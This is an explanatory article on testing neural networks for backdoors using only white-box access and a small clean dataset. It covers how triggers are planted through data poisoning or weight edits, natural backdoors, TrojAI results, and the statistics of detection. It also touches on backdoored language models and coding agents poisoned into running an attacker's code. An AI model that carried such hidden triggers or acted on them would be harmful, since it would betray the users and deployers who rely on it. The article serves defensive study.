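# Testing a Neural Network for a Backdoor with White-Box Access and a Small Clean Dataset

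## What a backdoor is and who has to look for one

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden rule that makes the network produce an attacker's chosen output when the input has a certain pattern or change, called the trigger. It leaves the network's other behaviour almost unchanged. Many researchers call it a trojan. Ordinary test inputs rarely contain the trigger, so a network with a backdoor can pass its tests and go into use. Testing for a backdoor means deciding whether a network has such a rule before it is used, often without help from the people who trained it.

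### A classifier, its weights and a trigger

Much of the research on backdoors concerns classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network classifier receives the image as a list of pixel values and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function. The results are called the layer's activations. The last layer gives a probability for every label, and the network outputs the most probable one. A training algorithm adjusts the weights over many passes through a large set of labelled examples until the outputs mostly agree with the labels. The finished network may have millions of weights, and a person can learn almost nothing about what it does by reading them one by one.

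Suppose an attacker has made a handwritten-digit classifier output "7" whenever a small white square appears in the bottom right corner of the image, whatever digit the image shows. The white square is the trigger, and "7" is the target label. Anyone who knows about the square can add it to an image to get a "7". On images without the square, the classifier works normally, so a handwritten 3 still comes out as "3".

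In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) were the first to demonstrate backdoors in image classifiers. They explained the idea with two parallel networks, one that classifies the image and one that only checks for the trigger. A final layer combines them and gives the attacker's output if the trigger is present. An attacker usually cannot add a second network, because the user fixes the architecture (the number, type and size of the layers). But Gu and colleagues showed that a single network of standard design can do both jobs, given suitable weights.

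Their digit classifier had an accuracy of 99.5% before the attack. The trigger was a bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in a corner that is always dark in ordinary images. In the main experiment, each attack made the classifier label one chosen digit as another, and the team tried all 90 combinations. With the single-pixel trigger, the error on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of the triggered images did not get the attacker's label.

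The team then tested American traffic signs, using stickers about the size of a Post-it note as triggers. The stickers showed a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. More than 90% of stop signs with a sticker were classified as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the untampered network. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office after putting a real yellow Post-it note on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

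Triggers have since become more varied. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) lists patches, faint images blended into the whole picture, colour filters, slight warping and patterns generated by an algorithm. The trigger can also be an ordinary object. In *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set*, Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2020) put a tennis ball into pictures of chihuahuas so that a pet classifier would label them as Abyssinian cats. The attacker can also choose how the trigger changes labels. It may send every input to one target label, as with the white square, affect only one class of input, or shift each class to the next.

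Two other failures can look like a backdoor from outside. One is an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to make a network misclassify it. Xiang and colleagues point out that the attacker typically computes a new alteration for each image and doesn't change the network, whereas a backdoor attack changes the network so that the same trigger works on many images. The other failure is poor training, which can leave a network repeatedly confusing two classes.

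### How backdoors get in

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes three ways to insert a backdoor. Data poisoning is the most common in the research literature. The attacker adds examples to the training data that link the trigger to the target label, and the network learns that link during normal training. The share of poisoned examples can be very small, as low as 0.005% in some published attacks. Since developers collect much of their data from the open web and cannot check all of it, even an honest organisation may train and supply a network with a backdoor without knowing it.

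An attacker who has the trained network can change its weights directly, without poisoning the training data. Reese and colleagues describe a way to do this to language models using only 15 clean samples and their poisoned counterparts. The trigger worked nearly every time in many of the tests, with a negligible loss of ordinary performance.

Finally, the attacker can hide the rule in the network's architecture, in a component such as an activation function or a pooling layer (a layer that condenses the numbers from the one before). Reese and colleagues consider this easier to discover, because most networks follow well-known published designs, and a buyer can compare the network with the published design and ask about any deviation. Backdoors in the weights are harder to find because there are no published values to compare them with.

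These concerns now extend to coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Trained to betray* how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead these agents to run an attacker's code.

It is unclear how often backdoor attacks happen outside the laboratory. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers were not being seen in the wild at the time, and that scans of models from public repositories with the programme's detection methods had found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. Other kinds of tampering do occur, such as model files that carry ordinary malicious code. The scans are some evidence that no such coordinated attack has happened, but detectors can miss backdoors.

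### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Two numbers describe a backdoored classifier. Clean accuracy is the fraction of ordinary inputs that it labels correctly. Among inputs not already given the target label, the attack success rate is the fraction that receive it once someone applies the trigger.

Suppose the digit classifier with the white-square backdoor labels 990 of 1,000 ordinary images correctly, for a clean accuracy of 99.0%. It labels 100 of the images "7" even without the square. Those 100 cannot show whether the trigger works, so the attack success rate excludes them. With the white square on each of the other 900 images, the classifier labels 882 of them "7". The attack success rate is 882/900, or 98.0%. An honestly trained classifier might compare as follows.

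| | Correct on 1,000 ordinary images | Clean accuracy | Changed to "7" by the square | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest classifier | 992 | 99.2% | 3 of 900 | 0.3% |
| Backdoored classifier | 990 | 99.0% | 882 of 900 | 98.0% |

The backdoored classifier scores high on both measures, and only the success rate distinguishes it from the clean one. A buyer can calculate clean accuracy from ordinary images, but would need to know about the white square to calculate the success rate. Gu and colleagues describe a user with this limitation, who accepts a network if it reaches an agreed accuracy on held-out images that the trainer has never had. The backdoored classifier would pass this test for any agreed accuracy up to 99%.

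Some papers define the success rate slightly differently. Popovic and colleagues count all the images, including those that already belong to the target class, and note that this matters little when the rate is close to 100%. In the example, their definition would give 98.2% instead of 98.0%, if the 100 images already labelled "7" keep that label. The difference is larger for weak triggers. On their definition, a square with no effect would score 10%, because a tenth of the images come out as "7" anyway, and 50% if there were only two equally common labels. It would score zero in both cases if the images from the target class were excluded.

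Popovic and colleagues observe that most attackers aim for a success rate above 95%. A tester still has to choose the minimum rate at which a trigger counts as a backdoor. The formal problem is to decide whether any trigger reaches that rate.

### The tester's position

The people who need to test a network for a backdoor often did not train it. Reese and colleagues give this as the reason TrojAI concentrated on finished models. Many organisations get models from vendors or open repositories, or adapt a model that somebody else trained, and can see little or none of the training data.

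The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, examined the use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The committees note that a company can download such a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the delivery company DoorDash told the investigators that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it had spent at least $5,000 each. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had a commercial agreement with a Chinese developer. Such a company holds the weights but has no contract under which it could demand the training data. Many users therefore could not find out whether a model has a backdoor by asking its developer, though none of this evidence shows that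 the models have one.

A model can also pass through several people's hands between the original developer and the user, and each person who modifies it has an opportunity to add a backdoor. People often retrain a downloaded model on new data and publish the result, and others modify it again. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), an analysis of the public repository Hugging Face, found that 7% of downloads were of models that had been modified in this way at least twice.

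A backdoor can also survive retraining. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on American traffic signs and retrained its last layers on ordinary pictures of Swedish signs. The new network was 74.9% accurate on ordinary Swedish signs, but the trigger lowered its accuracy to 61.6%. When the original network had no backdoor, the same trigger lowered the retrained network's accuracy only from 72.7% to 70.2%.

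Markovic (2026), in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, reports on guidance that urges organisations to verify a model's origin before they test it. A confirmed origin makes it less likely that a third party altered the weights before the organisation received them, but it gives no assurance about the data that the original developer used.

The tester has white-box access, which means knowing the network's full architecture and weights. The tester can run the network on any input, read its internal activations and compute gradients, which measure how much the output would change with a small change in each pixel or weight. The tester also has a small amount of clean data, perhaps 10 to 100 inputs per class. These are ordinary inputs, with correct labels where needed, to which nobody has applied a trigger. According to Xiang and colleagues, the set is small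 because such users often have neither a large dataset nor the computing power for training, and they have too few examples to train a replacement network.

The tester doesn't have the training data, an example of the trigger, or a trusted copy of the network. Reese and colleagues found that a backdoor is much easier to detect when researchers add it to a known public model by further training, because a tester can subtract the original weights and look for something odd in the difference. A tester can't make this comparison for a network trained from scratch.

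Some users lack white-box access. Popovic and colleagues consider a developer who must check a model for a safety-critical system. Much as in the case above, the developer has a few clean samples and a single copy of the model, but can only submit inputs and observe outputs because the supplier ships the model as a sealed program or an online service. A tester with the weights can do everything this developer can, and can also use the gradients to search for a trigger.

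### Checking a model and checking an input

Other defences against backdoors address different questions and need different materials, so a good result for one of them says little about the others.

One approach is to search the whole training set for poisoned examples, which an attacker planted, ideally before training a new network on the remaining data. Someone who received only the network cannot do this. It also would not help against an attacker who changed the weights after training, since the data would then be clean.

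A defender can also examine inputs while the network is in use and reject those that seem to carry a trigger. Reese and colleagues describe one such method, STRIP, which overlays other images on the incoming one and measures how much the network's predictions vary. An ordinary image soon becomes unrecognisable and the predictions scatter, whereas a strong trigger tends to keep forcing the same label. An attacker's input contains the trigger, which gives this defender a large advantage over someone who tests the model in advance and must determine whether a trigger exists without having seen one. Popovic and colleagues argue that in safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars, the developer must nevertheless check the model first rather than wait for an attack on a user.

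Removal is a separate task, in which the defender assumes that the network may have a backdoor and alters it to weaken the trigger's effect while trying to preserve its normal performance. TrojAI scored such repairs by multiplying two fractions, the share of the attack success rate that the repair eliminated and the share of the original accuracy that it kept. If a repair brought the digit classifier's success rate down from 98% to 9.8% and its clean accuracy from 99% to 97%, it would score 0.90 × 0.98, or about 0.88. Reese and colleagues warn that a repair always reduces accuracy and may leave part of the backdoor in place. Repairing a clean network therefore lowers its accuracy with no benefit.

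## Stating the question: does any trigger reach the success rate?

A tester who doesn't know the trigger has to ask whether any trigger would work, and the answer depends on which triggers count and how often they must succeed. Pham and Sun (2022) stated this question precisely for image classifiers in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*.

In their definition, a trigger is a stamp, a rectangle of pixels that replaces part of the image. The attacker puts the same stamp at the same position on every image. The stamp has a success rate of θ for a target label if, at some position, it makes the network give that label to a fraction θ of the stamped test images. Verifying that a network has no backdoor means showing that no stamp of a given shape reaches θ.

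### The decision problem

The same definition works for triggers other than stamps. Let f be the network, D the distribution of ordinary inputs and T the trigger family, which is the set of triggers the tester considers. Each trigger τ in T turns an input x into a triggered input τ(x). With x drawn at random from D, the attack success rate of τ for a target label t is

ASR(τ, t) = Pr[ f(τ(x)) = t, given that f(x) ≠ t ].

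The condition f(x) ≠ t leaves out inputs that already receive the target label. The tester then has to decide the following:

*Given f, D, T and a threshold θ, is there a trigger τ in T and a label t for which ASR(τ, t) ≥ θ?*

For the digit classifier with the white-square backdoor, T might contain all 3-by-3 patches at any position. If the white square is one of them, the answer is "yes" at a threshold of 90%, because the square's success rate is 98%.

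One working trigger is enough to answer "yes", and anyone can check it by applying it to new images, but a "no" is a claim about every trigger in T. A 3-by-3 patch in a 28-by-28 greyscale image has 676 possible positions, and each of its nine pixels can take 256 values. That makes about 3 × 10²⁴ patches, too many to try one by one. The tester also doesn't know the target label, so they have to consider every label.

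The probability in the formula allows a trigger to fail on some inputs, as most real triggers do. It also makes the answer depend on D. A sticker that works on daylight photographs of traffic signs might fail at night, so D should resemble the inputs the network will receive in use.

The question leaves out clean accuracy because the tester can measure it separately, though some definitions include it. In *Detecting Backdoors in Neural Networks Using Novel Feature-Based Anomaly Detection*, Fu, Veldanda and colleagues (2020) require a backdoored network to be almost as accurate on ordinary inputs as one without a backdoor, and to have a success rate of at least 1 − ε for some small ε, which means a θ close to 100%.

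### Which triggers count

T has to exclude some triggers, or every network would count as having a backdoor. Suppose T contained a trigger that replaces the whole image with a clear picture of a 7. Any competent digit classifier would output "7" every time, so the trigger's success rate would be 100%. Pham and Sun therefore limit the size of the stamp.

A limit on trigger size can be too loose even if it is far smaller than the whole image. Reese and colleagues tested TrojAI's traffic-sign classifiers by optimising square patches in the top right corner of images 256 pixels wide. Patches 48 pixels wide cover only 3.5% of the image, but they had consistently high success rates on both clean and backdoored networks, apparently because the network treated the patch as the main sign. With patches 16 pixels wide, the median success rate was typically below 20%.

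T must also limit how much a trigger can vary with the input. If a trigger could be any function of the image, an attacker could compute a separate adversarial example for each image and call the whole procedure one trigger. A success rate of θ would then mean only that a fraction θ of the inputs can each be altered to produce the target label. This is the problem of adversarial robustness, whereas a backdoor needs a single trigger that works on many inputs. Pham and Sun exclude general input-specific triggers because verifying their absence would be at least as hard as verifying robustness, but they would allow some simple functions of the image, such as a colour filter.

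In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) offer a more general way to choose T. Their basic requirement is that a person would still classify the triggered image as before. Since nobody can compute this, they limit the distance between the original and triggered images instead. The distance is the number of changed pixels for patches, the largest change to any pixel for faint overlays, and a difference in style for colour filters.

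A "no" applies only to the triggers in T. None of the attacks that Tao and colleagues had reviewed used small changes to an image's frequencies (its mix of coarse and fine detail), but they guessed that clean networks might also be vulnerable to such changes. They found triggers of this kind in 20 clean networks, with an average success rate of 89.40%. Other triggers are hard to express as a change to an image. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes semantic triggers, such as a car of a rare colour, which can occur in an unmodified photograph. To include this trigger in T, a tester would need a procedure that changes the colour of cars in images.

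### Choosing the threshold

A high θ misses weak backdoors. If a planted trigger works on 85% of inputs and θ is 95%, the correct answer to the formal question is "no", even though the trigger would work for an attacker most of the time. TrojAI also tested detectors on backdoors with deliberately low success rates.

If θ is low, patterns that nobody planted can reach it, including universal adversarial perturbations. *BackWeak* (2025) defines a universal adversarial perturbation as a single small change that makes a network misclassify a large fraction of inputs when added to each one. The wrong answers don't have to share a label. If a perturbation changes the label of 90% of inputs and there are ten labels, the wrong answers could be spread fairly evenly, with a success rate of only about 10% for each target label. If most of the wrong answers are the same label, the perturbation behaves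 like a trigger.

With θ at 80%, Pham and Sun found two such triggers, one for the label "2" and one for "5", in a small digit classifier they had trained only on clean data. They suggest that the relatively low threshold and universal adversarial perturbations may together explain the result.

Raising the threshold θ removes some of these cases. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) reports the success rates of triggers found by optimisation on three clean networks: 81.42% for handwritten digits, 73.66% for German traffic signs and 90.48% for faces. All three networks would count as backdoored at a threshold of 70%, two at 80%, one at 90% and none at 95%. But a threshold of 95% would also miss any planted backdoor that worked 90% of the time.

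A tester cannot settle borderline cases from a finite sample, whatever the threshold. Suppose θ is 90% and the best trigger has a true success rate of 89.9%. The correct answer is "no", but the rate measured on a random sample of 900 images would typically be off by about one percentage point, so the tester could easily get 90.5% and answer "yes".

Allowing a gap δ below the threshold θ makes the question testable. The tester must answer "yes" if some trigger reaches θ and "no" if every trigger stays below θ − δ. If the best trigger's success rate falls in between, either answer is acceptable. With θ at 90% and δ at 10 percentage points, the tester only has to distinguish 90% from 80%, and 900 images are more than enough to do that for a single trigger chosen in advance. The number of images needed grows roughly as 1/δ², so a gap of 0.1 points would take about 10,000 times as many images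 as a gap of 10 points.

Pham and Sun also use a gap, but around the probability that no stamp works on all K images in a sample. Their verification method repeatedly draws such samples and checks whether any stamp works on every image. A stamp with a success rate of at least θ works on all K images with a probability of at least θᴷ, so the probability that no stamp does is at most 1 − θᴷ. With θ at 0.9 and K at 5, this bound is about 0.41. Their δ of 0.01 makes the gap run from 0.40 to 0.42 in that probability, which is not the same as a margin of one percentage point in the success rate.

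### Backdoors that affect one class

An average over all classes can hide a trigger that affects only one of them. Suppose the white square turns 98% of 3s into 7s and has no effect on other digits. Of the 900 test images that the network does not already label "7", 100 show a 3, and the square changes 98 of them to 7s. The success rate is 98/900, or 10.9%, which is far below any sensible threshold. With 43 equally common classes, it would be 2.3%.

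TrojAI used many triggers of this kind, which Reese and colleagues call class-conditional. When creating the networks, the programme's test team often also put the trigger on images from other classes and left their labels correct. This taught the network to respond only to the combination of the trigger and the source class.

To include these backdoors, the tester can ask whether there is a trigger τ, a source class s and a target label t such that τ makes the network classify at least a fraction θ of the inputs from s as t. Tao and colleagues define a backdoor this way and treat a trigger that works on every class as a special case. The revised question also covers triggers that shift each class to the next. Fu and colleagues trained a digit classifier with such a trigger, which succeeded 95.17% of the time. If the digits are equally common, the original formula would give a success rate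 of about 11% for any one target label, because each label receives images from only one class.

The revised question takes more work to answer, because the tester has to consider each pair of source and target classes. Ten classes give 90 pairs, 43 give 1,806, and 1,000 give 999,000. For each pair, the tester can use only the clean inputs from the source class. Clean networks are also more likely to have a working trigger, because it has to work on inputs from only one class. Tao and colleagues found a trigger that made a clean network classify every cat image as a bird. The trigger covered 6% of the image, and a fixed function computed its position and pattern from each input.

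### A working trigger or a planted one

In the decision problem, a network is "backdoored" if a working trigger exists. The word can also mean that someone planted a backdoor. Tao and colleagues use the first meaning and compare backdoors to software vulnerabilities, which are dangerous whether a programmer introduced them deliberately or by mistake.

Reese and colleagues define a trojan by behaviour, as a backdoor that makes a network act in a specific way when presented with a specific trigger. TrojAI instead scored detectors on whether they could identify the networks in which the test team had planted a trigger. Since poor training and adversarial examples can both look like a trojan, the test team tried to make its networks accurate and robust against adversarial examples. False positives remained a major problem throughout the programme, and the research teams had to build filters to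 remove them.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) mixes the two meanings. It calls a classifier clean if it performs its task and is not susceptible to an attacker-planted trigger. It describes this condition as purely behavioural, so any network that gives the same label as a clean one on every input is also clean. But whether an attacker planted a trigger depends on the network's history.

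The two meanings disagree in the following cases. The first four assume that no other trigger in T reaches θ.

| Case | Did someone plant a backdoor? | Does a trigger in T reach θ? |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning failed, and the network never learned the trigger | Yes, or at least tried | No |
| The planted trigger works 60% of the time and θ is 90% | Yes | No |
| Later retraining removed the backdoor | Yes | No |
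| The planted trigger is a colour filter and T contains only patches | Yes | No |
| An honestly trained network has a natural backdoor | No | Yes |
| A universal adversarial perturbation in T reaches θ for one label | No | Yes |

A detector with only the weights and clean data cannot always tell whether a network was attacked. If an attack and an honest training run produced identical weights, it would have to give the same answer for both. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) make a similar argument about training data. They pasted computer-generated hats onto cat photographs in ImageNet, a large image dataset, and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to other pictures then made the trained network more likely to label them as cats. Genuine photographs of cats in hats could teach the same rule. The tennis ball is a natural trigger in ImageNet, because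 adding one to an image can make a normally trained network output "tennis ball". Xiang and colleagues used a tennis ball as a planted trigger in a different classifier.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence needs an assumption about the data or the attack. They assume that the planted trigger is the strongest feature in the training set, meaning that adding an example with the trigger changes the trained model more than adding an example with any other feature. They argue that any stronger feature would make a better trigger, and a defence would then have no basis for singling out the planted one.

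Cryptographic work uses another definition. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a backdoor comes with a key that gives its holder significantly more power over the network than anyone else has. A natural trigger that anybody with the weights can find would not meet this definition, and some planted backdoors might not either. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) describes how to construct effective alternative triggers for a poisoned classifier without the original trigger or the training data.

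### Natural backdoors

Tao and colleagues found at least one natural backdoor in each of the 56 normally trained models they downloaded. Their searches, designed for several kinds of trigger, found 315, whereas existing scanners found at most 65. In one ImageNet classifier, adding a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels caused 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to be given the same label. The patch covered 0.9% of the image, compared with 4.6% for a patch that triggered a planted backdoor in another network. In a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, inserting the word "tomatoes" changed the classification of 90% of the test reviews.

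If T includes all these triggers and θ is 90% or lower, a test for working triggers will flag many networks with no planted backdoor. A flag is useful to someone who wants to know whether an attacker could exploit the network, but it is weak evidence that the supplier tampered with it. Trigger size does not settle whether a trigger was planted, since *EX-RAY* (2021) reports that natural triggers can be small and planted ones large. Natural triggers often resemble strong features of the target class, such as the eyes and beak of a junco, a small bird.

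Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, distinguish natural backdoors from universal adversarial perturbations by their cause. A natural trigger is a feature of the training data that the network has learned to associate with a label, whereas an attacker computes a perturbation that need not resemble anything in the data. The distinction is hard to apply in practice because Chen and colleagues also find their natural triggers by optimisation. Either kind counts in the decision problem if it belongs to T and reaches the success rate θ, whatever its cause.

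TrojAI examined natural backdoors because they might explain its false positives. The evaluation team first took each research team's best detector in each round and selected the clean networks that at least half of these detectors misclassified. This produced 126 candidates among the 1,730 clean networks in the first 12 rounds, or 7.3%. In the nine rounds with enough candidates to analyse, the share ranged from 4% to 14%.

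The team then compared the candidates' training settings with those of 10,000 random groups of clean networks. Candidates tended to have stronger adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist adversarial examples. In the fifth round, half of the candidates had been trained on grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets. Neither pattern appeared in every round, and the comparison did not show that the candidates contained working triggers.

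In a second experiment, the team searched directly for triggers in the traffic-sign classifiers of the eleventh round. They optimised patches of three sizes, placed in the background or on the sign, and repeated each attack five times from different starting points. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5–15% of its area and matched the planted triggers most closely. Success rates were broadly similar on clean and backdoored networks, but only backdoored networks had some small patches on the sign with very high success rates.

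Most of that tail came from the planted backdoors. Of the patches that had success rates above 80% on backdoored networks and started from a class with a planted trigger, 73% produced the same label as that trigger, and most looked similar to it. Once the team removed patches that shared a source or target label with a planted trigger, the results for clean and backdoored networks were again similar, and no small patch on the sign exceeded 80%. The report's concluding sentence reverses this condition, contradicting its own results. The planted triggers almost always worked, so a threshold of 90% would have separated the two groups here.

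The patches also needed the right content. Plain black squares and random noise placed in the background had no effect at any size. On the sign, small patches of noise or of an unfamiliar sign almost always had success rates below 10%, although some small black patches succeeded more often.

Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities were less severe than planted triggers and did not appear to distort the programme's scores. The 93.82% patch found by Tao and colleagues shows that their conclusion does not hold for every network. Training may explain part of the difference, because the traffic-sign classifiers had some protection against adversarial examples, whereas the downloaded ImageNet network was trained in the ordinary way.

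The third TrojAI experiment used a broader idea of natural vulnerability, in which changing an irrelevant feature raises the error rate. In the report's example, a classifier has learned to associate football pitches with schools, so an army could disguise a base by building a pitch. The team trained a classifier on more than a million satellite images and compared its error rates by time of day, month, cloud cover and map zone. For military facilities, the error rate between 8:00 and 9:00 differed from the rate at other times by 14.3 standard errors. The team tried many time windows and kept the one with the largest difference, which exaggerates such figures. The errors had no particular target label, so they are not a backdoor under the formal definition.

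The report has a chapter on natural trojans in large language models, but its experiments cover only planted ones. The experiments measured attention, the weight a model gives each earlier word as it processes text. In tests with five prompts per trigger, two backdoored versions of Google's Gemma 2 each gave more attention to their own trigger word than the clean model did.

Chen and colleagues studied natural backdoors in language models that analyse, search or repair computer code. They tested six models in 44 combinations of model, task and target label, and found that natural backdoors were common even in the large models. Bias in the training data was one cause, and the training procedure had little influence. The natural triggers were less effective than planted ones, but inputs containing them were hard to tell apart from clean inputs because the two were closely mixed inside the network.

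## What a small clean dataset can and cannot show

The simplest use of clean data is to run the network on it and look for wrong answers. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) explain in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* that many poisoning attacks other than backdoors aim to make a classifier less accurate, so a drop in accuracy on held-out images can reveal them. A successful backdoor causes no such drop, so the tester will see it at work only if a clean image happens to contain the trigger.

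### Meeting the trigger by accident

Suppose the trigger occurs naturally in a fraction p of ordinary inputs. The probability that n independent inputs all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one contains it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a randomly drawn clean input has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering the backdoor, a tester with 1,000 such inputs has about a 0.1% chance of having at least one that triggers it. The tester would need about 693,000 inputs for a 50% chance and about 3 million for a 95% chance.

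Even then the tester might not notice, because a classifier with 99% accuracy gets about 10 of 1,000 ordinary images wrong, and one more error would not stand out. Some triggers also never occur naturally, such as the bright corner pixel that Gu and colleagues used.

If an event has not happened in n independent trials, a tester can conclude only that its probability is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This is the "rule of three", and it holds because at p = 3/n the chance of seeing no events is about e⁻³, or 5%. For 1,000 inputs the limit is 0.3%, which is 3,000 times higher than one in a million. The limit also applies only to how often the trigger occurs naturally, and an attacker can put the trigger on every input they send.

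### Measuring the success rate of one trigger

Clean data is much more useful once the tester has a candidate trigger. The tester can apply the trigger to each clean image and count how many predictions switch to the target label. Xiang and colleagues use clean images to search for a small change to the images that moves at least a chosen fraction of one class to another label. They note that the images don't need correct labels if the network is accurate, because the tester can group them by the network's outputs.

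A few clean images can be enough to show a trigger's effect. Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023), in *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection*, assume a set of 30 or fewer, though they use it to check inputs rather than the model. Their method copies part of an incoming image into each clean one. If that part contains a trigger, the model should give most of the altered images the same label as the incoming image.

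The count gives an estimate of the attack success rate, with a margin of error. Suppose a trigger changes 47 of 50 images, or 94%. The exact binomial interval at 95% confidence runs from 83.5% to 98.7%. If the true rate were at the lower end, the probability of 47 or more hits would be 2.5%. If it were at the upper end, the probability of 47 or fewer would be 2.5%. The tester can answer "yes" if the threshold θ is 80%, but the result is inconclusive if θ is 90%, because the interval includes 90%. If 470 of 500 images had changed, the lower end would be about 91.5%, and the tester could answer "yes" for a θ of 90% as well.

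Hoeffding's inequality allows the tester to plan the number of images in advance, without knowing the true rate. For n independent inputs and a margin ε,

Pr[ |measured rate − true rate| ≥ ε ] ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives n = ln(40)/(2ε²). A margin of 10 percentage points (ε = 0.1) requires 185 inputs, and a margin of 5 points requires 738. The bound is conservative when the true rate is close to 0 or 100%. For example, 174 hits in 185 inputs give a binomial interval of about 90% to 97%, much narrower than 10 points either way.

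With ten classes, 21 clean images per class would provide the 185 images, since those from the target class don't count. A trigger that affects only one source class is harder to measure. If the tester has 10 images from that class and the trigger works on all of them, the true success rate could be as low as 74% at 95% confidence. If it works on 100 out of 100, the lower bound is 97%.

Popovic and colleagues found that 32 clean images were enough for their search. That many images give only a rough measurement of a trigger's success rate, since 31 hits in 32 are compatible with any rate from 84% to 99.9%. But a rough measurement is enough if the success rates on clean and backdoored networks are far apart. When the team searched for image-warping triggers and scored them with a smoothed version of the success rate, the best triggers averaged at most 48.1% on clean networks and at least 97.8%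 on backdoored ones.

### Testing on fresh inputs

These intervals assume that the tester chose the trigger without using the images on which its success rate is measured. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 patches on the same 50 images and keeps the best. If each patch has a true success rate of 80%, it has a 0.57% chance of succeeding on 47 or more images. If the results are also independent, about six patches will do this well, and the chance that at least one does is 99.7%. With 47 successes, the tester would report a success rate of 94% and an interval starting at 83.5%, which excludes the true rate of 80%.

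Optimisation can make the problem worse because it fits the trigger to the particular images. With a single image, the search produces an adversarial example. With five, it may find a pattern that depends on details of those five and fails on most others. The risk grows with the number of pixels the trigger can change and shrinks with the number of images it has to work on.

The remedy is to hold some images back. A tester with 300 usable images might search with 100 and keep 200 to test the finished trigger. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin of 9.6 percentage points. If the search produces one candidate for each of ten labels, there are ten chances of a lucky result. A margin of 10 points then requires 300 held-back images, instead of the 185 needed for a single candidate.

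The held-back images no longer provide a fair test once a result on them has influenced the search. A tester who adjusts the search after a disappointing result and tests again on the same images is again choosing whichever trigger does best by chance. The search images and the held-back images should also be independent of each other. If they include neighbouring frames of the same video, the final test largely repeats the search.

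### Why "no" is harder than "yes"

One working trigger is enough to conclude that the network has a backdoor. If a trigger works on 198 of 200 fresh images, its success rate is at least 96.4% at the same confidence level, which meets a 90% threshold regardless of how the tester found the trigger. Failing to find a trigger doesn't justify concluding that the network has no backdoor in the same way.

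To answer "no" from measurements alone, the tester would have to measure every trigger in the family T, and all the measurements would have to be accurate at once. The union bound shows how many images this takes. It states that the probability of at least one error is no more than the sum of the probabilities of the individual errors. With N triggers, each measurement can therefore have an error probability of at most 0.05/N, and Hoeffding's inequality gives

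n = ln(2N/0.05) / (2ε²).

For the 3-by-3 patches on a 28-by-28 grey image, N is about 3.2 × 10²⁴. A margin of 10 percentage points then requires about 3,000 images for one target label and 3,120 for all ten. If the best patch's measured success rate on these images were below 80%, the tester could conclude that no patch has a true success rate of 90% or more.

The number is small because it depends on the logarithm of N. Each additional pixel in the patch multiplies N by 256 but adds only about 277 images. For one target label, a 5-by-5 patch would take about 7,400 images, and a pattern that could change all 784 pixels would take about 218,000.

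Many testers have fewer than 3,000 images. With 1,000, the margin for 3-by-3 patches is 17 percentage points, and with 100 it is 55, which is too wide to be useful. The union bound probably overstates how many images are needed, since two patches that differ by one shade in one pixel will usually have almost the same success rate.

Computation is the greater obstacle. Testing every patch on 3,000 images would take about 10²⁸ runs of the network, or 300 billion years at a billion runs per second. The tester can search for the best trigger and risk missing it, or try to prove from the weights that no trigger in the family works. Pham and Sun's method attempts such a proof, with a statistical test over repeated small sets of images.

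### When the clean data is not like the data in use

All these calculations assume that the clean inputs are a random sample of those the network will receive. A larger sample doesn't help if it comes from the wrong distribution. Suppose 30% of the photographs in use show night scenes, but the clean set contains only daylight ones. If a trigger works on 95% of daylight images, its overall success rate could be anywhere from 66.5%, if it never works on night scenes, to 96.5%, if it always does. If θ is 90%, testing more daylight images can't show whether the overall rate reaches it.

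The source of the data matters too. Xiang and colleagues suggest using images independent of the training set, such as a second database of dog breeds. Popovic and colleagues consider an attacker who delivers the model with a few clean samples. Such an attacker could choose images on which the trigger works poorly, and a tester who used them would underestimate the trigger's success rate. The tester would be safer collecting at least the held-back images independently.

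### Estimating very rare outputs from the weights

Since the tester has the weights, they might try to calculate how often a rare output occurs instead of waiting for it to appear. Wu and Hilton (2024) call this problem low probability estimation in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They assume a known input distribution and an output property whose probability is too small to measure by random sampling.

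The search for a backdoor can take this form if the tester draws a random patch along with the random images. If exactly one 3-by-3 patch works, a random draw will pick it about once in 3 × 10²⁴ tries. The average rate at which random patches produce the target label would not reveal that patch, because ordinary mistakes would produce the label far more often than the patch would. The tester would need to estimate the probability of an event that rarely happens by accident, such as a single patch changing 50 images to the same label.

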